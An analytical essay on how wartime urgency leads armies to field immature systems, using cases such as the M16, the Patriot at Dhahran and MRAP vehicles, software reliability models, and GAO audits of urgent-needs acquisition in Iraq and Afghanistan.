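# Wartime urgency and the rapid fielding of immature systems in Iraq, Afghanistan, Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

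## What testing establishes and what urgency removes

Armies normally spend years testing a weapon, vehicle or piece of software before fielding it, which means issuing it to troops for real operations. An army at war often decides that it cannot wait. It then either fields an immature system, one that tests have not yet shown to work reliably in the conditions of its use, or keeps its current system and shortens the checks that its people make each time they use it. Either choice may save lives if the equipment works well enough and arrives in time, but people may also die because a fault that testing would have found appears in combat, or because nobody examined a target carefully enough before approving a strike.

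The main cases come from five recent wars. US-led forces fought in Afghanistan from 2001 and in Iraq from 2003. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Israel's war in Gaza began in October 2023, and the United States went to war with Iran in February 2026.

### The normal order

*Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, describes the order in which American weapons should be tested and produced. First, in developmental testing, engineers from the manufacturer and the government test whether the system meets its specifications, starting with single components and working up to the whole. Then, in operational testing, ordinary users try the system in realistic conditions, and evaluators judge whether it works in its mission. This requires real units, so the manufacturer builds a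 small first batch, called low-rate production. Federal law (*10 U.S.C. § 4171*) bars a major program from going beyond low-rate production until the initial operational test is complete. Full production and general fielding follow. In June 2025, GAO found that 79 major programs expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first capability, and a war can easily end before then.

A rifle is simple enough to show what each stage can find. The M16 became the basic American infantry weapon in Vietnam, it jammed, and in 1968 an Army committee compared its reliability across all the data it could get. Bruno, Krause and colleagues (1968), in *M16 Rifle System Reliability and Quality Assurance Evaluation*, gave these rough averages:

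| Source of the data | Conditions | Rounds per malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Factory acceptance firing | New rifles, controlled setting | 1,922 |
| Endurance test | Rifles that had passed the factory firing; the manufacturer adjusted them along the way | 3,040 |
| Troop training | Soldiers at three US posts | 2,293 |
| Panama field trial, January 1968 | Salt spray, swamp, rain forest, dust; about 5,700 rounds per rifle | 296 |
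| Reports from Southeast Asia | War | 12,400 |

The acceptance firing and the endurance test are inspections of finished rifles, not developmental tests, but like developmental tests they check whether a rifle performs to specification in a controlled setting. The Panama trial was much closer to an operational test. It imitated conditions in South Vietnam, and the rifles jammed more than six times as often as they had in the factory firing. Ammunition accounts for part of the gap, since the Panama rifles fired cartridges with two different powders and the factory used only one. With the factory's powder alone, the Panama rifles jammed once every 512 rounds, still nearly four times the factory rate. Bruno and colleagues inferred that the endurance test did not represent how the rifle performed in the field.

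Ordinary users expose another kind of fault, which engineers with proper cleaning supplies will not discover. Inadequate cleaning explained about 78% of the rifle malfunctions that soldiers reported in training at Fort Polk. In Vietnam, according to HistoryNet, the troops had no cleaning kits made for the weapon, and the first cleaning instructions came only in mid-1967. The rifle's unchromed chamber also corroded in the humidity, however often they cleaned it.

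The Army did all this in the wrong order. The Panama trial came when the M16 was already in general use in the war. Time's *Defense Powder Pains* reported that about 135,000 were in Vietnam when the Defense Department ordered a modification to all of them. By July 1968 Bruno and colleagues judged the M16 basically reliable, about as good as the M14 rifle, but the Army had reached that point partly by using the M16 in combat.

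The gap between the stages also appears in systems other than rifles. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) compares developmental and operational results for 44 large Army systems from 1995 to 2004, and describes the optimism of developmental figures as well known. It suggests four likely causes: in developmental tests, highly trained people stand in for ordinary users, nobody plays the enemy, the operators often know the script in advance, and engineers simulate some functions instead of running them.

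Operational tests also miss some faults. They are short and use only a few units, so they are bad at finding metal fatigue or the effects of age. DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees them, concedes in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that live tests across all combat scenarios are not feasible. Some faults will therefore appear only after fielding. But faults are hard to count in combat, which probably explains why the rate in the last row of the table, 12,400 rounds per malfunction, is some forty times better than the rate in Panama. Bruno and colleagues thought the reports from the war probably left some malfunctions out.

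### Overlap and correction

Urgency often leads to concurrency, which means producing and fielding a system while testing continues, but it seldom eliminates these stages entirely. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2020) uses the term more broadly, for any overlap between development, testing and production. GAO's *Missile Defense* of April 2012 gives a clear example of the risk. The US Missile Defense Agency took delivery of 12 interceptors with a new version of the part that strikes the incoming warhead. It flight-tested two of them, in January and December 2010, and both tests failed. The agency's investigators concluded that the design did not work as intended, but ten more interceptors of that design already existed.

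Much of the case for concurrency rests on the update cycle, the process of finding a failure in use, fixing it and getting the fixed version into use. The Patriot, an American air defense system, went through one such cycle in the 1991 Gulf War, and every date in that cycle is on record. The Army had designed the Patriot to shoot down aircraft and cruise missiles over Europe and to move every few hours. In the Gulf it stayed in fixed positions and faced Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles, which flew more than twice as fast as those targets.

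GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to a timing error in the Patriot's computer. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and lost a little precision when it converted the count for use in calculations. The error grew the longer the system ran. After 8 hours, the area of sky in which the radar looked for the incoming missile had shifted by 20%. After about 20 hours, the shift reached 50%, and the system could no longer track a Scud.

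Israeli data on the Patriot's tracking error reached the system's project office in Alabama on February 11. Army officials had a correction ready for release on February 16. On February 21 they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. On February 25 a battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, which had been running for more than 100 hours, failed to track a Scud. The missile hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The corrected software arrived the next day, ten days after it was ready, because the Army had to arrange air and ground transport in wartime. Until then, restarting the system every few hours would have removed the error, and each restart took 60 to 90 seconds.

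The Patriot may have been mature for its original job, but not for round-the-clock duty against Scuds. Nobody had expected it to run continuously for long periods, and GAO mentions an endurance test only after the failure. A system's maturity depends on the conditions it is used in, and a war can change those suddenly.

The conditions are harder to specify for artificial intelligence. Browne and Bailey (2025) argue in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that the Pentagon's nine-level scale of technology readiness was designed mainly for hardware and does not suit AI. A model can reach level 7, which requires demonstrating a prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. One of their examples is a target recognizer that works well in clear weather but fails in fog. They add that retraining can make a ready model unready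 again. If so, an update may fix one fault while putting into service a version that nobody has fully tested.

### Three checks

A hurried army can drop testing before fielding, verification at each use, or assessment of the results afterward. Verification here means whatever a person does to confirm that a particular shot or target is right. Each check provides different knowledge, so an army that drops one cannot compensate simply by doing more of another.

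Testing provides knowledge about the design. From 1964 most M16 ammunition used a new powder because, Time reported, the maker of the old one could not mass-produce it to specification. According to the firearms writer Bartocci, the new cartridges reached Vietnam before the Army had tested rifle and ammunition together. The powder made the rifle fire faster, and some kinds of malfunction are associated with a high rate of fire. Soldiers could not have discovered this by inspecting their rifles, because the fault lay in the combination of rifle and powder. In Panama, where all the rifles had a redesigned buffer (the part that cushions the moving bolt), the new powder gave fewer malfunctions than the old.

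Verification means checking an individual case. A target recommendation system is software that proposes people, buildings or objects for attack, for a human to approve or reject. If testing has established that 5% of its recommendations are wrong, then about 50 out of 1,000 will be wrong, but the test result doesn't show which ones. Only human review, in which a person checks each recommended target before approving it, can catch those 50, and only if the reviewer has time and looks at something besides the machine's output. Even then the check is imperfect. Military operators have sometimes trusted automation blindly and sometimes rejected its advice outright, as Browne and Bailey point out. The controversy over Israeli targeting in Gaza is largely about this check. Testing is still needed alongside review, because an officer who approves one target at a time, and seldom hears what the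 strike actually hit, cannot work out the error rate.

Assessment after use is the easiest check to give up, because skipping it causes no immediate failure. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder. Portable recorders existed, but US commanders in the Gulf declined to use them for fear that they would shut the system down unexpectedly, an understandable worry for crews expecting Scuds. Israeli commanders did use recorders, and the data revealed the timing error. Without those recordings, there would probably have been no correction to send to Dhahran.

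### The cost of waiting

Troops also die waiting for equipment. In February 2005 Marine Corps commanders requested armored vehicles that would protect crews from roadside bombs and other weapons. They filed the request as an urgent operational need, a formal way to get equipment faster than normal purchasing can supply it. By mid-2008, according to GAO's *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008), roadside bombs accounted for about 75% of casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Defense Department ordered thousands of the new vehicles, called MRAPs, before operational testing began. Most met the requirement for blast protection in the first phase of tests, but every manufacturer's vehicles had shortcomings in reliability, handling and safety. For a crew, the relevant comparison is with the vehicle they ride in now, and a new one that breaks down too often may still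 be much better.

Testing does not explain the whole delay. Developmental tests of the MRAP began in March 2007, more than two years after the request. The Marine Corps had first answered the request with armored versions of its existing Humvee, and commanders spent the next 18 months asking for something stronger. More generally, GAO says that managers of weapons programs often blame testing for delays when the tests have only exposed problems that optimistic plans left out.

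Delay can also harm civilians. The Patriots in Saudi Arabia and Israel were deployed to defend cities as well as bases, and withdrawing them for an endurance test in January 1991 would have removed whatever protection they gave.

The argument that testing delays fielding now extends well beyond emergencies. In November 2025 the US Secretary of Defense ordered less oversight of testing to speed up fielding. DOT&E wants to greatly reduce or even end the separation between contractor, developmental and operational tests. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that staff cuts had weakened DOT&E's capacity for oversight.

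The Army's newest small arms, the M7 rifle and M250 automatic rifle, came through a fast-track program of this kind. In trials, soldiers reported ill effects from the gas the weapons gave off, and most M250s with the new electronic sight would not stay zeroed (aligned with the point of impact). *DOT&E Report on Next Generation Squad Weapons, Ammunition and Fire Control*, a summary of those results on the trade site Soldier Systems, adds that the program had already fielded over half of the planned issue.

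### The evidence from the five wars

Government audits and test reports from Iraq and Afghanistan record dates, orders and defects in detail but contain much less about what happened to the crews. Researchers have tried to measure that with a few before-and-after comparisons, but armies rarely hand out equipment at random, so the units that received it may have differed from the rest anyway. Researchers in Ukraine have studied how fast units and manufacturers change their drones. Hit rates are also available, but they depend on what counts as a hit and on which missions go unrecorded. The M16's figure of 12,400 rounds is a reason to be cautious about such numbers.

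Public evidence on Gaza is mostly soldiers' testimony and officials' replies. The soldiers were close to the events, but outsiders cannot check their accounts against military records. Inquiries into the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, reconstruct a single event in detail, but that event drew attention because it went so badly.

Formal models and laboratory experiments help explain such outcomes. A model gives an exact answer under its assumptions, but those assumptions may not fit any real war. In an experiment, researchers can change one factor, such as how long people have to check a recommendation, and hold the rest fixed, but the volunteers are not officers in combat.

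## Models of when to field early and what use can teach

Software companies face a choice similar to the army's. They can release a program now and fix the faults that customers run into, or keep testing and lose sales in the meantime. In 1979 and 1980 two reliability researchers, Amrit Goel and Kazu Okumoto, published a model of this choice that gives an exact best date for release. The same reasoning applies to an army, though it would have to count lives and lost equipment, which is much harder than counting money.

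### When to stop testing

Suppose a new system contains a faults, and each fault that is still hidden turns up in testing at the same rate, b per week. Testers then find faults at a rate of b times the number still hidden, so they find many at first and fewer as the stock runs down. The expected number found by week T is

m(T) = a(1 − e^(−bT))

With 100 faults and b = 0.1 per week, testers find half the faults in the first seven weeks, half the remainder in the next seven, and so on.

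Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009), in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, set out the costs that Goel and Okumoto attached to this curve. Fixing a fault costs c1 during testing and a larger amount, c2, once the system is in use. Each week of testing costs c3, which can include the cost of delay. If the system's life ends at week L, the total expected cost of fielding it at week T is

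C(T) = c1·m(T) + c2·[m(L) − m(T)] + c3·T

Testing should stop when another week of it would cost as much as it saves. At week T, testers are finding ab·e^(−bT) faults per week, and each one they find saves c2 − c1. The best time to stop therefore satisfies

ab·e^(−bT)·(c2 − c1) = c3

and solving for T gives

T* = (1/b) ln[ab(c2 − c1)/c3]

If ab(c2 − c1) is no larger than c3, even the first week of testing costs more than it saves, and the army should field the system at once. The army should never field the system if T* is longer than the system's life.

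Here are four cases for a system with a = 100 and b = 0.1 per week. The units of cost are arbitrary.

| Cost of a week's delay (c3) | Extra cost of a fault in use (c2 − c1) | Best testing time | Faults left at fielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | about 30 weeks | 5 |
| 50 | 10 | about 7 weeks | 50 |
| 100 | 10 | none | 100 |
| 50 | 100 | about 30 weeks | 5 |

The first three rows illustrate the usual argument for haste, in which the best testing time falls to zero as delay becomes more harmful. But war can also make faults more harmful, because a breakdown under fire may kill the crew. In the last row, delay and faults are each ten times as harmful as in the first, and the best testing time is the same. Urgency therefore justifies cutting tests only if the harm from delay rises faster than the harm from faults.

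At the best time to field a system, c3/[b(c2 − c1)] faults remain, however many it started with. A system that starts with 200 faults should therefore get seven more weeks of testing than one that starts with 100, and both should reach the troops with the same number left. If a ministry sets one deadline for all its systems, those that started with the most faults will still have the most when fielded.

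### Whose losses count

The model's most serious omission is harm to people whose losses the decision-maker does not count. Suppose each week of delay does 50 units of harm and each fault left in the fielded system does 100, of which 90 fall on civilians near the target. An official who counts only the other 10 will test for 7 weeks and leave 50 faults, while a full count would lead to 30 weeks of testing and leave 5. The total harm from delay and faults is about 5,300 units with the short test and about 2,000 with the long one. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal the problem, because the official applied the formula correctly but left out the harm to civilians.

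The opposite error is also possible. An official who expects to be blamed for a defective vehicle, but not for the deaths of crews waiting for it, will set c3 too low and test for too long. The Marines who asked for armored vehicles in 2005 had some reason to suspect that this was happening.

The formula also needs values for a and b, which nobody knows in advance. Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, replayed a record of 397 faults from the testing of one program, refitting the model at regular intervals as a manager would have to. They assumed that a fault cost $100 to fix before release and $15,000 after. The model first indicated release after 30,500 units of testing time, but the best time, which could be known only in hindsight, was about 79,400. Releasing at 30,500 would have cost about 21% more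 than the minimum, while waiting until 51,000 would have cut the excess to 0.3%.

That result comes from a single record, and the calculation assumes there were no faults beyond the 397, which Nagaraju and Fiondella admit is unlikely. Still, a hurried army could easily make the same mistake. The model's first estimate that testing has gone on long enough rests on little data, and a decision-maker who wants to field the system has a strong incentive to accept it.

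### How fast use improves a system

For equipment that people keep repairing and modifying, engineers often use a different curve. James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, noticed it in failure records in the 1960s, and Larry Crow later gave it a statistical form at the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA). It describes reliability growth, the fall in a system's failure rate as people find and correct its faults. Under the Duane or Crow-AMSAA law, the expected total number of failures after t sorties is

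N(t) = λt^β

Here λ sets the scale and β the pace of improvement. The failure rate is constant if β equals 1, falls as the system improves if β is below 1, and rises as the system gets worse if β is above 1. The failure rate at any moment is the slope of the curve, λβt^(β−1).

If λ = 5 and β = 0.5, the system has failed 50 times after 100 sorties and now fails on about one sortie in 4. After 10,000 sorties it has failed 500 times and fails on about one in 40. A hundredfold rise in sorties has cut the failure rate tenfold. Another tenfold cut, to one in 400, would take a million sorties in total and 4,500 more failures.

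This is the best argument for learning in combat, because an army at war can accumulate sorties much faster than a test range. A force that flies 1,000 sorties a day reaches 10,000 in ten days, while a range that flies 20 a day needs more than a year. But the 500 failures then happen in combat, and β stays at 1 unless somebody diagnoses the failures and corrects the faults quickly enough to keep up.

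Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, attribute the slowdown in improvement to some faults causing failures much more often than others. Engineers find and remove the frequent ones first, and each removal improves reliability a lot. Later faults take longer to find, and removing one of them helps less. In their record of a military-style command and control system under test, total running time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose only from 289 to 1,054 units, which is close to the square-root pace of the example above.

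Goel and Okumoto's model assumes every fault causes errors at the same rate, so it probably makes the later weeks of testing look more productive than they are. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A single user could safely ignore a fault like that, but with 5,000 copies running around the clock, it would cause an error somewhere about once a year.

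### What a clean record proves

Sometimes a commander needs to know whether a system is already reliable enough, and the best news a test can bring is a run without any failures. The zero-failure rule gives the length of run required. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the tester needs a run so long that a system failing at rate p would get through it no more than 5% of the time:

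(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

For a failure rate of 1%, n comes to 299 trials. For 1 in 10,000, it is about 30,000. A handy approximation is 3/p.

Under this rule, a single failure raises the number of trials needed to support the 1% claim from 299 to 473. Even a system that fails only 0.5% of the time, half the allowed rate, has only about a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. Armies therefore have an incentive to accept weaker evidence, which may sometimes be the right decision.

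The trials must also resemble the use. A Patriot could have passed 299 eight-hour runs and still failed at Dhahran.

Each software update adds to the difficulty, because failure-free sorties are evidence only about the version that flew them. Littlewood and Strigini note that an attempted fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit on how much worse a bad fix can make a program. They see no way to rule this out except running the new version for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. In the strictest case, the count of failure-free sorties restarts with each update. An army that updated its drones after every 300 sorties could then never show a failure rate much below 1%, even if every sortie succeeded. Fast correction may well be improving the drones, but it leaves little evidence of how reliable they are.

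How much of a system's earlier record still applies after a change depends on the kind of change. Littlewood and Strigini accept that small, successive improvements can build trust where the design is simple and engineers understand how its parts affect one another. Engineers can also rerun old tests on the new version, which at least guards against the return of old faults. But Littlewood and Strigini report that in some large programs, fixes eventually become as likely to do harm as good. Retraining a neural network is especially problematic because it can change the system's behavior on inputs unrelated to the fault.

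Their broader argument concerns very high reliability, such as the requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours in civil aircraft. Suppose an observer starts with no particular belief about a program and then watches it run for t0 hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the probability that it runs for another t hours is

t0/(t0 + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only one half. To expect a billion failure-free hours from this kind of evidence alone, an observer would first have to see a billion. Other evidence helps less than one might hope. For example, if a contractor's methods have produced a sufficiently reliable product five times out of five, the same kind of reasoning gives a probability of (5 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 86%, that the sixth will also be reliable enough.

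Littlewood and Strigini returned to the argument some 20 years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but it was now uncertain whether the simulation, and the program that judges its results, could be trusted. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, beyond which nobody can demonstrate reliability. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect.

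Most weapons can be far less reliable than an airliner. Even the 1993 paper noted that military systems often have lower safety requirements than civil ones, because the advanced technology that makes them less safe also protects their users from the enemy. Thirty sorties are enough to tell a drone that hits half the time from one that hits a tenth of the time. The argument is strong when a rare failure would be catastrophic, such as an air defense battery shooting down a friendly aircraft or a target recommendation system selecting a house full of civilians.

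### When use can replace testing

In the release model, each fault in use costs c2 only once because repair is assumed to be instantaneous and perfect. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) lists this assumption among the model's foundations. In practice, a fault keeps causing failures until the correction reaches the people who need it.

It is easy to extend the model to cover this. Suppose a fault causes r failures a week across the whole force, and each failure does harm h. People notice a share v of the failures and trace them to the right cause, and the fix arrives w weeks after the first one they trace. On average the fault causes 1/v failures before anyone recognizes it and another r × w while the troops wait. Leaving aside the cost of the repair itself,

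c2 ≈ h(1/v + rw)

Suppose a fault causes two failures a week. If people recognize half of them and the fix then takes a week, the fault causes about four failures before it is fixed. If they recognize one in twenty and the fix takes ten weeks, it causes about forty. The harm per failure is the same, but c2 is ten times as high, and with b = 0.1 that justifies about 23 more weeks of testing before fielding. A fast update cycle can substitute for testing to the extent that it lowers c2, which also depends on how often people recognize failures.

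Use reveals a fault quickly only if the fault causes frequent failures. At 500 sorties a week, a fault that shows up once in 10,000 sorties takes 20 weeks on average to cause its first failure, and the campaign may be over by then. A short test would probably miss it too. For such rare failures, Littlewood and Strigini suggest using separate mechanisms to catch the software's errors, so that safety does not depend on the software alone. They cite draft guidance for the British nuclear industry that bars anyone from assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Human review of a recommended target is one such separate mechanism. It helps most when the reviewer and the machine make different mistakes, but they may make the same ones. In experiments that Littlewood and Strigini describe, programs written by separate teams for the same task failed together more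 often than chance would explain, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. A blurred image, for example, could mislead both an officer and a classifier.

People also have to notice failures and attribute them to the right cause. An FPV pilot knows at once when the picture disappears, but not whether the cause was jamming, a weak battery or a fault in the new software. An officer who approves a strike on the wrong house may never find out. In that case v in the formula is close to zero and 1/v is very large, and fixing faults faster cannot compensate because nobody knows the fault exists.

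Each failure must do little harm. An army may prefer to lose 500 small drones while it learns rather than wait, but it cannot accept 500 strikes on civilians, however much it learns from them. This condition is partly moral, because h, the harm from each failure, depends on whose losses the army counts.

The fix has to be both written and delivered quickly. The Patriot's correction was finished in time but delivered too late. Some later release models include repairs from the start. *Modeling Software Release Time and Software Patch Release Time*, for instance, sets the release date and the patch date together.

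Finally, conditions must stay stable long enough for the correction to be useful. If the enemy changes its jamming every eight weeks, an army that takes five weeks to find and fix the resulting fault gets three weeks of use from the correction, while one that takes nine finishes after the jamming has changed again. Drone makers in Ukraine work under this kind of pressure. Lessons carried from one war to the next also depend on conditions staying similar. Small Wars Journal's *Contemporary American Military Innovation* observes that recent American innovations had succeeded in combat, but not in the kind of combat their designers ultimately intended them for.

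A cheap drone that misses often and visibly can meet all these conditions, but a system that helps choose whom to bomb may meet only one, if engineers can change its software quickly.

### Rosen and Kuo on armies that change

An army can learn from a failure only if it recognizes it as one. The political scientist Stephen Rosen, in *Winning the Next War*, thought this a serious obstacle in wartime. Combat produces plenty of information, but officers interpret it using their existing measures of success. If those measures are wrong, the army may get steadily better at the wrong task, and it must relearn what to measure before it can innovate. For example, a headquarters that counts targets struck per day would record a faster review process as an improvement even if more of the strikes hit the wrong people.

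Rosen thought peacetime innovation usually mattered more than wartime innovation. In peacetime, respected senior officers can develop a new theory of how to win and open up careers for the younger officers who practice it, though this can take decades.

In *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Colonel Mykyta Zhuiko of the Ukrainian armed forces disputes Rosen's time scale. Ukraine created a separate branch of its forces for unmanned systems in February 2024, two years after the full-scale invasion, and Zhuiko counts this as major innovation by Rosen's criteria. In his view, Rosen correctly described industrial-era armies, whose research was slow and centralized, but Ukraine could draw on civilian technology, small-unit experiments and constant feedback from the front.

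Zhuiko has a good case on speed, but the reply does less to answer Rosen's point about measurement, because that problem is mildest with drones. A drone pilot and the pilot's commander usually know whether the drone got through, while results in other parts of a war are less clear.

Kendrick Kuo argues in a 2021 draft paper, *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation*, that innovation is most likely to weaken a military service when its commitments grow while its resources shrink. The service then gambles on a new capability and pays for it by cutting older ones before it has good reason to think the new one works. In war, it discovers that the new capability can't do the job alone and that the enemy can exploit the gap left by the cuts. Its units then have to recover older methods.

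Kuo's main example is the British army between the world wars, which formed armored brigades almost entirely of tanks and expected them to fight with very little help from infantry or artillery. The German army also built up its armor, but it mechanized the combined methods of tanks, infantry and artillery developed by the end of the First World War. The British did badly against the Germans in North Africa in 1941 and 1942. The strategy scholar Christopher Tuck (2023) uses the case to argue that the quality of changes matters more than their number, and adds that British doctrine had been radical and forward-looking.

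Kuo's theory shows that the release model also leaves out the old equipment. Troops who can go back to their old radio when the new one fails lose some time, but they may lose a battle if the army has already scrapped the old radios or stopped training people to use them. Keeping the old system in service for a while lowers c2 and makes early fielding safer, though it takes money and people that an army at war may not have.

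Rosen would probably have doubted that the danger is common. After searching extensively for bad innovations in the American military, Rosen reported no clear-cut case and concluded that its mistakes had come from failing to innovate. Kuo replies that scholars rarely study harmful innovation because they have tended to define innovation as change that improves performance. The criticism is fair, but Kuo's evidence is a single comparison, meant to test whether the theory is plausible, and British defeats in the desert may have had other causes.

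Kuo also limits the theory to changes made in peacetime, when an army gets no feedback from combat. In war, a bad choice should become clear sooner. Tuck describes most wars as a race between the two sides to correct the mistaken assumptions they started with, so an army can survive some bad choices if it corrects them faster than its enemy corrects its own. But an army that has already given up its older equipment and skills has less to fall back on while it makes those corrections.

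## Audits and test reports on equipment rushed to Iraq and Afghanistan

American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan fought enemies who changed their methods faster than the Pentagon normally bought equipment. Roadside bombs, or improvised explosive devices, caused most of the casualties. In response, the Pentagon built a second purchasing system alongside the normal one and put at least $76.9 billion into it between fiscal years 2005 and 2010, according to GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2011). Auditors examined this system several times while it was running. They could compare dates, budgets and test results and question the officials responsible, so there is good evidence on its timelines and costs.

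### From a unit's request to a fielded system

The Pentagon called a request a joint urgent operational need if it concerned more than one military service. GAO's *Urgent Warfighter Needs* (2012) and GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2010) describe the route it took:

1. An officer in Iraq or Afghanistan, usually a colonel or above, wrote up the need and submitted it.
2. The American command in that country reviewed the request and endorsed it.
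3. Central Command, the headquarters in charge of both wars, endorsed it in turn.
4. The Joint Staff in the Pentagon validated the need if leaving it unmet would seriously endanger people or threaten an operation.
5. The Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell assigned the need to a sponsor, usually one of the military services.
6. The sponsor chose an organization to buy or develop the equipment, such as a program office or a laboratory, and in most cases found the money.
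7. That organization signed a contract, arranged whatever testing the schedule allowed and delivered the first items to a unit.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense set up the Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell in September 2004 to remove obstacles, but it couldn't allocate money and had to persuade the services to pay. The Army's Rapid Equipping Force, created in 2002, had more freedom because it could approve a unit's request itself and then supply existing or commercial equipment. The Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization (JIEDDO) grew out of a 2003 Army task force and reported directly to the Deputy Secretary from 2006. It handled most requests related to roadside bombs and had its own funds from Congress, about $19 billion over the six years.

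By 2011 GAO had identified at least 31 bodies with a significant role in urgent needs, and eight processes for handling them. Officials at two of the commands that depended on the system complained that there were too many.

Most urgent requests raised no question of testing. The Army's own process received perhaps 10 or 20 requests a year before the wars and about 290 a month in 2009, but Army officials told GAO that about 97% of them were for equipment the Army already had. For example, an artillery unit sent to patrol as infantry needed fewer howitzers and more armored vehicles. The joint process was much smaller. It received 283 requests between August 2004 and February 2010, and a larger share of them were for new equipment.

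### Where the time went

The original goal was to meet the most pressing needs within 120 days. Officials at the Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell found this difficult and informally extended the limit to two years.

For the 2012 audit, GAO measured projects against the longer limit. From the 70 joint needs that the Joint Staff had validated between April 2008 and December 2010, it selected all 14 with estimated costs above $100 million and another 14 at random from the rest, then had to drop three. The remaining 25 needs had led to 45 projects, because the Pentagon sometimes tried several solutions to one request. GAO had an actual or expected fielding date for 30 of the projects.

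Of those 30 projects, 26 met or expected to meet the two-year goal, which was fast by the standards of major weapons programs. But seven of the 26 had not yet delivered anything, and their managers' forecasts are somewhat doubtful because 19 of the 30 projects had already fallen behind their first estimates, 12 by three months or more. The sample also overrepresents expensive needs, and GAO warned against generalizing the results to all urgent needs.

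Timing started only at validation, which makes the system look faster than it was. In 13 earlier cases with adequate records, it took between 6 and 446 days for a joint request to be endorsed in the theater after it was written. Officers often had no training in how to fill in the request, and some reviewers, also untrained, rejected requests based on personal preference. When a unit went home, its replacement had to learn the process from scratch.

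Funding problems caused much of the delay after that. For the 2010 audit, GAO studied 23 requests in detail, 11 of them joint, six from the Army and six from the Marine Corps. Finding funds lengthened the wait for 11 of the 23. Communications equipment for Afghanistan arrived 474 days after the theater command endorsed the request, and for 131 of those days officials could not agree on which service would pay. A mobile scanner for explosives took 509 days, including 293 that the Army spent moving money from other purposes and about four more months on the contract.

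Testing also took time, though often less than the testers wanted. In one project they asked for three or four months, but the schedule allowed eight weeks. In another, JIEDDO tested two detectors for buried bombs containing little or no metal, and both failed at first. The Army Research Laboratory corrected one, the Minehound, but engineers couldn't fix the other as quickly. The failures contributed to a ten-month wait for funding. The delay was probably worthwhile, because a detector that misses bombs may be worse than none if soldiers trust it.

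In 2004 Congress authorized the Secretary of Defense to order the rapid purchase of equipment if soldiers had died for lack of it, and to have a senior official waive laws and regulations that stood in the way, including those on testing. By the end of 2009 the Pentagon had used this authority only four times, for a total of $170 million. The services showed little interest in it because it could take money from their existing programs. Tight schedules therefore probably cut more testing in these wars than formal waivers did.

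### New technology and the Defense Science Board

Immature or complicated technology delayed equipment in 14 of the 23 cases, half of which also had trouble with funding. The Active Denial System, which uses electromagnetic radiation to drive people back, never reached the troops who asked for it, because engineers could not make it a suitable size or adapt it to wartime conditions. In May 2005 the command in Iraq asked for bomb-disposal suits with night vision in the helmet. Two organizations tried to build a prototype, but neither had succeeded when GAO reported five years later.

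According to GAO's summary, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded in July 2009 that a rapid response must rest on proven technology and established manufacturing methods. The board warned that attempting new development on an urgent schedule risks both delay and a system that doesn't meet the need. It recommended fast-tracking requests that mature technology could meet and sending the rest to the Pentagon's scientists as a high priority.

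In the 2012 figures, off-the-shelf purchases took four months to reach troops after a contract was signed, against nine for projects that developed new technology. Measured from validation, the medians were 13.5 months for off-the-shelf purchases and 11 for new technology, which appears to contradict the board. But only four of the fielded projects developed new technology, and three of those served the same surveillance need. All four built on work that had begun before the request, while buyers of off-the-shelf items usually had to start from nothing and took 9.5 months to reach a contract. All four development projects missed their own schedules.

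The comparison also omits failures like the night-vision helmet, because its median includes only projects that were fielded. These numbers therefore do not refute the board's rule, though the rule should allow that "new" technology can arrive quickly if somebody began developing it years before.

The board also wanted a permanent agency for rapid purchases, separate from the slower system for major weapons. It thought the Pentagon had done little to turn its wartime improvisations into a lasting capability. Several officials opposed creating another organization, and the Secretary of Defense had publicly asked why it was necessary to bypass the existing ones.

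### Whether anyone measured the results

A system could meet the two-year delivery goal and still fail to give troops what they had asked for. Angel Fire, an aircraft-mounted surveillance system for countering roadside bombs, reached Iraq in about a year, but it worked only in daylight, and the troops had asked for surveillance around the clock. It stayed in use for more than 18 months before the command withdrew its request in December 2008 and the Pentagon scheduled the aircraft for removal. Joint officials told GAO that the service responsible had not tracked how well the system worked and had sent no feedback after the first delivery.

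The joint process had no formal way to report such failures. In 2007 the Joint Staff drafted a rule that would have created one. The commands running the wars objected that they were busy with operations and that feedback was the services' legal duty. The services replied that the commands used the equipment and should report on it. The draft failed partly because of this dispute.

Record-keeping made the problem worse, because none of the databases GAO examined recorded whether fielded equipment was effective. Army staff had instructions to close a request if they heard nothing for 120 days after the scheduled delivery, so the Army could mark a need as finished without confirming that anything had arrived.

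Most of the organizations GAO surveyed for its 2011 audit reported that they did not collect all the data needed to judge how their equipment performed. One said its evidence of success was largely anecdotal. Another measured effectiveness by readiness levels, though a jammer in working order can still fail to stop a bomb.

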